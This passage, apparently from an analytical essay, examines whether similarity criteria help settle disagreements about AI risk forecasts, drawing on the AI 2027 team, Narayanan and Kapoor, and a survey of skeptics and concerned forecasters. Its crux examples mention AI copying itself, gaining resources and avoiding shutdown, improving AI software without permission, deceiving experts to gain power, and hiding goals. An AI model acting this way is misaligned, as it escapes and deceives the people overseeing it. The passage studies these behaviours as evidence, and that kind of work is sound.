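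The four differences largely have the same source. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". The team expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and to become so capable that earlier judgments about its limits no longer apply. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside obstacles, such as a lack of real-world data, to slow any such loop. Someone who changed their mind about this would probably change several scores at once. A forecaster who counts matching features would treat that change as several separate reasons to switch precedents.

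In the Asterisk statement, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed, or at least stopped being useful, if strong AGI is in use within the decade. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The *AI 2027* team named no condition there that would count against their own view, but they gave median forecasts for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. These were two to four years later than their forecasts when they published the scenario. By August 2026, their timelines had become slightly shorter again, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

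An earlier test could prove one side wrong before strong AGI arrives, but the two sides have struggled to find one. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Both sides think AI may match or beat expert humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Both could happen without favoring either view, and the two groups were still working on better measures when they published the statement.

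A commenter proposed a harder case, in which AI does 60 or 70 percent of the work of AI research while people still supply the original ideas. OpenAI's researchers described something similar in 2026, crediting people with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models. Each side could reasonably cite this as support, because research speeds up, as *AI 2027* predicts, but people remain the bottleneck, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

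### Whether criteria only relocate the dispute

These cases support a serious objection to similarity criteria. Suppose someone argues that the Spanish conquests are a good precedent for AI because both involve agency. An opponent can deny that agency decided those conquests, or that AI will have it. But the two were already arguing about whether AI will act on its own and what happens if it does. On this view, the criterion only moves the dispute from the precedent to the feature, just as a weighted mixture moves it to the weights.

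Blake and Yael's case is good evidence for the objection. They had a named set of features and an agreed test, yet they would have stayed at least 19 percentage points apart even if they had agreed about the result. The way people choose classes on causal grounds also supports the objection, because those grounds already contain much of the answer.

But the dispute may still have become easier to work on by moving. Evaluators can test whether a model can copy itself to another computer, but not whether AI is like a conquering army. The skeptics in the joint study distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. If evaluators found that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent. That is still low, but the skeptics committed to the increase before seeing the result.

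Naming a feature therefore helps when people can observe, before any disaster, to what extent AI has it, and when both sides agree beforehand which way a given result should move their estimates. The second condition is easy to overlook, but without it even a precise measurement won't settle the disagreement, because each side can say that any result supports its view.

A system's ability to copy itself passes both tests. Nine of the eleven skeptics and eight of the eleven concerned participants would become more worried if evaluators found it together with the ability to gain resources and avoid shutdown. The other three concerned participants would become less worried, partly because the discovery would show that testing works. Copying by people also passes both tests, but no one disputes that people can copy software cheaply.

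Speed passes the test only if it means how fast AI improves AI. One proposed crux was an AI that, without being asked, writes software that is better at writing AI software and uses it without permission. All eight concerned participants who answered, and nine of the ten skeptics, said this would make them more worried. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept self-improvement as evidence against their view. Both sides know what to look for, although the dispute over METR's findings at Anthropic shows that self-improvement is hard to measure.

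The speed of economic change fails as a criterion, even though statisticians routinely measure growth, because the participants disagreed about what fast growth would imply. If the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, ten of them would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their estimates. Some took such growth as a sign that AI was dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it. A forecaster who admits only precedents with rapid economic change would first have to settle which interpretation is right.

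The capability gap mostly fails as well. If AI solved new mathematical problems, seven of eight concerned participants would become more worried, but six of nine skeptics would not change their estimates. High test scores wouldn't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor either, because they doubt that the tests measure what real jobs require. Better tests could narrow the dispute about what AI can do, but they would not settle how much power that ability gives it, which is what matters for control.

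Evaluators can observe some parts of agency, such as how long a system works without instructions and whether it looks for ways around an obstacle. Seven of ten skeptics and five of seven concerned participants would become more worried if a leading model showed that it could deceive human experts over a sustained period to gain power. But the two groups disagreed most about what goals future systems will have. Skeptics argued that only a few of the many possible goals would make killing people worthwhile. Concerned participants replied that nearly any ambitious goal gives a system reasons to take resources and prevent interference. Tests on present systems provide some evidence about the goals of future ones, but a more capable system might have different goals or hide the ones it has.

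Dependence on human cooperation is also only partly measurable. Researchers can measure how often a system needs help, and new laws are public. All eleven concerned participants and six of the skeptics would worry less if governments adopted a certain set of AI regulations. But the groups disagreed about whether people would act in time. Skeptics cited regulators' caution toward self-driving cars, while concerned participants cited the weak response to climate change. Both examples are about whether people will give something up to prevent harm, which no test of an AI system can measure.
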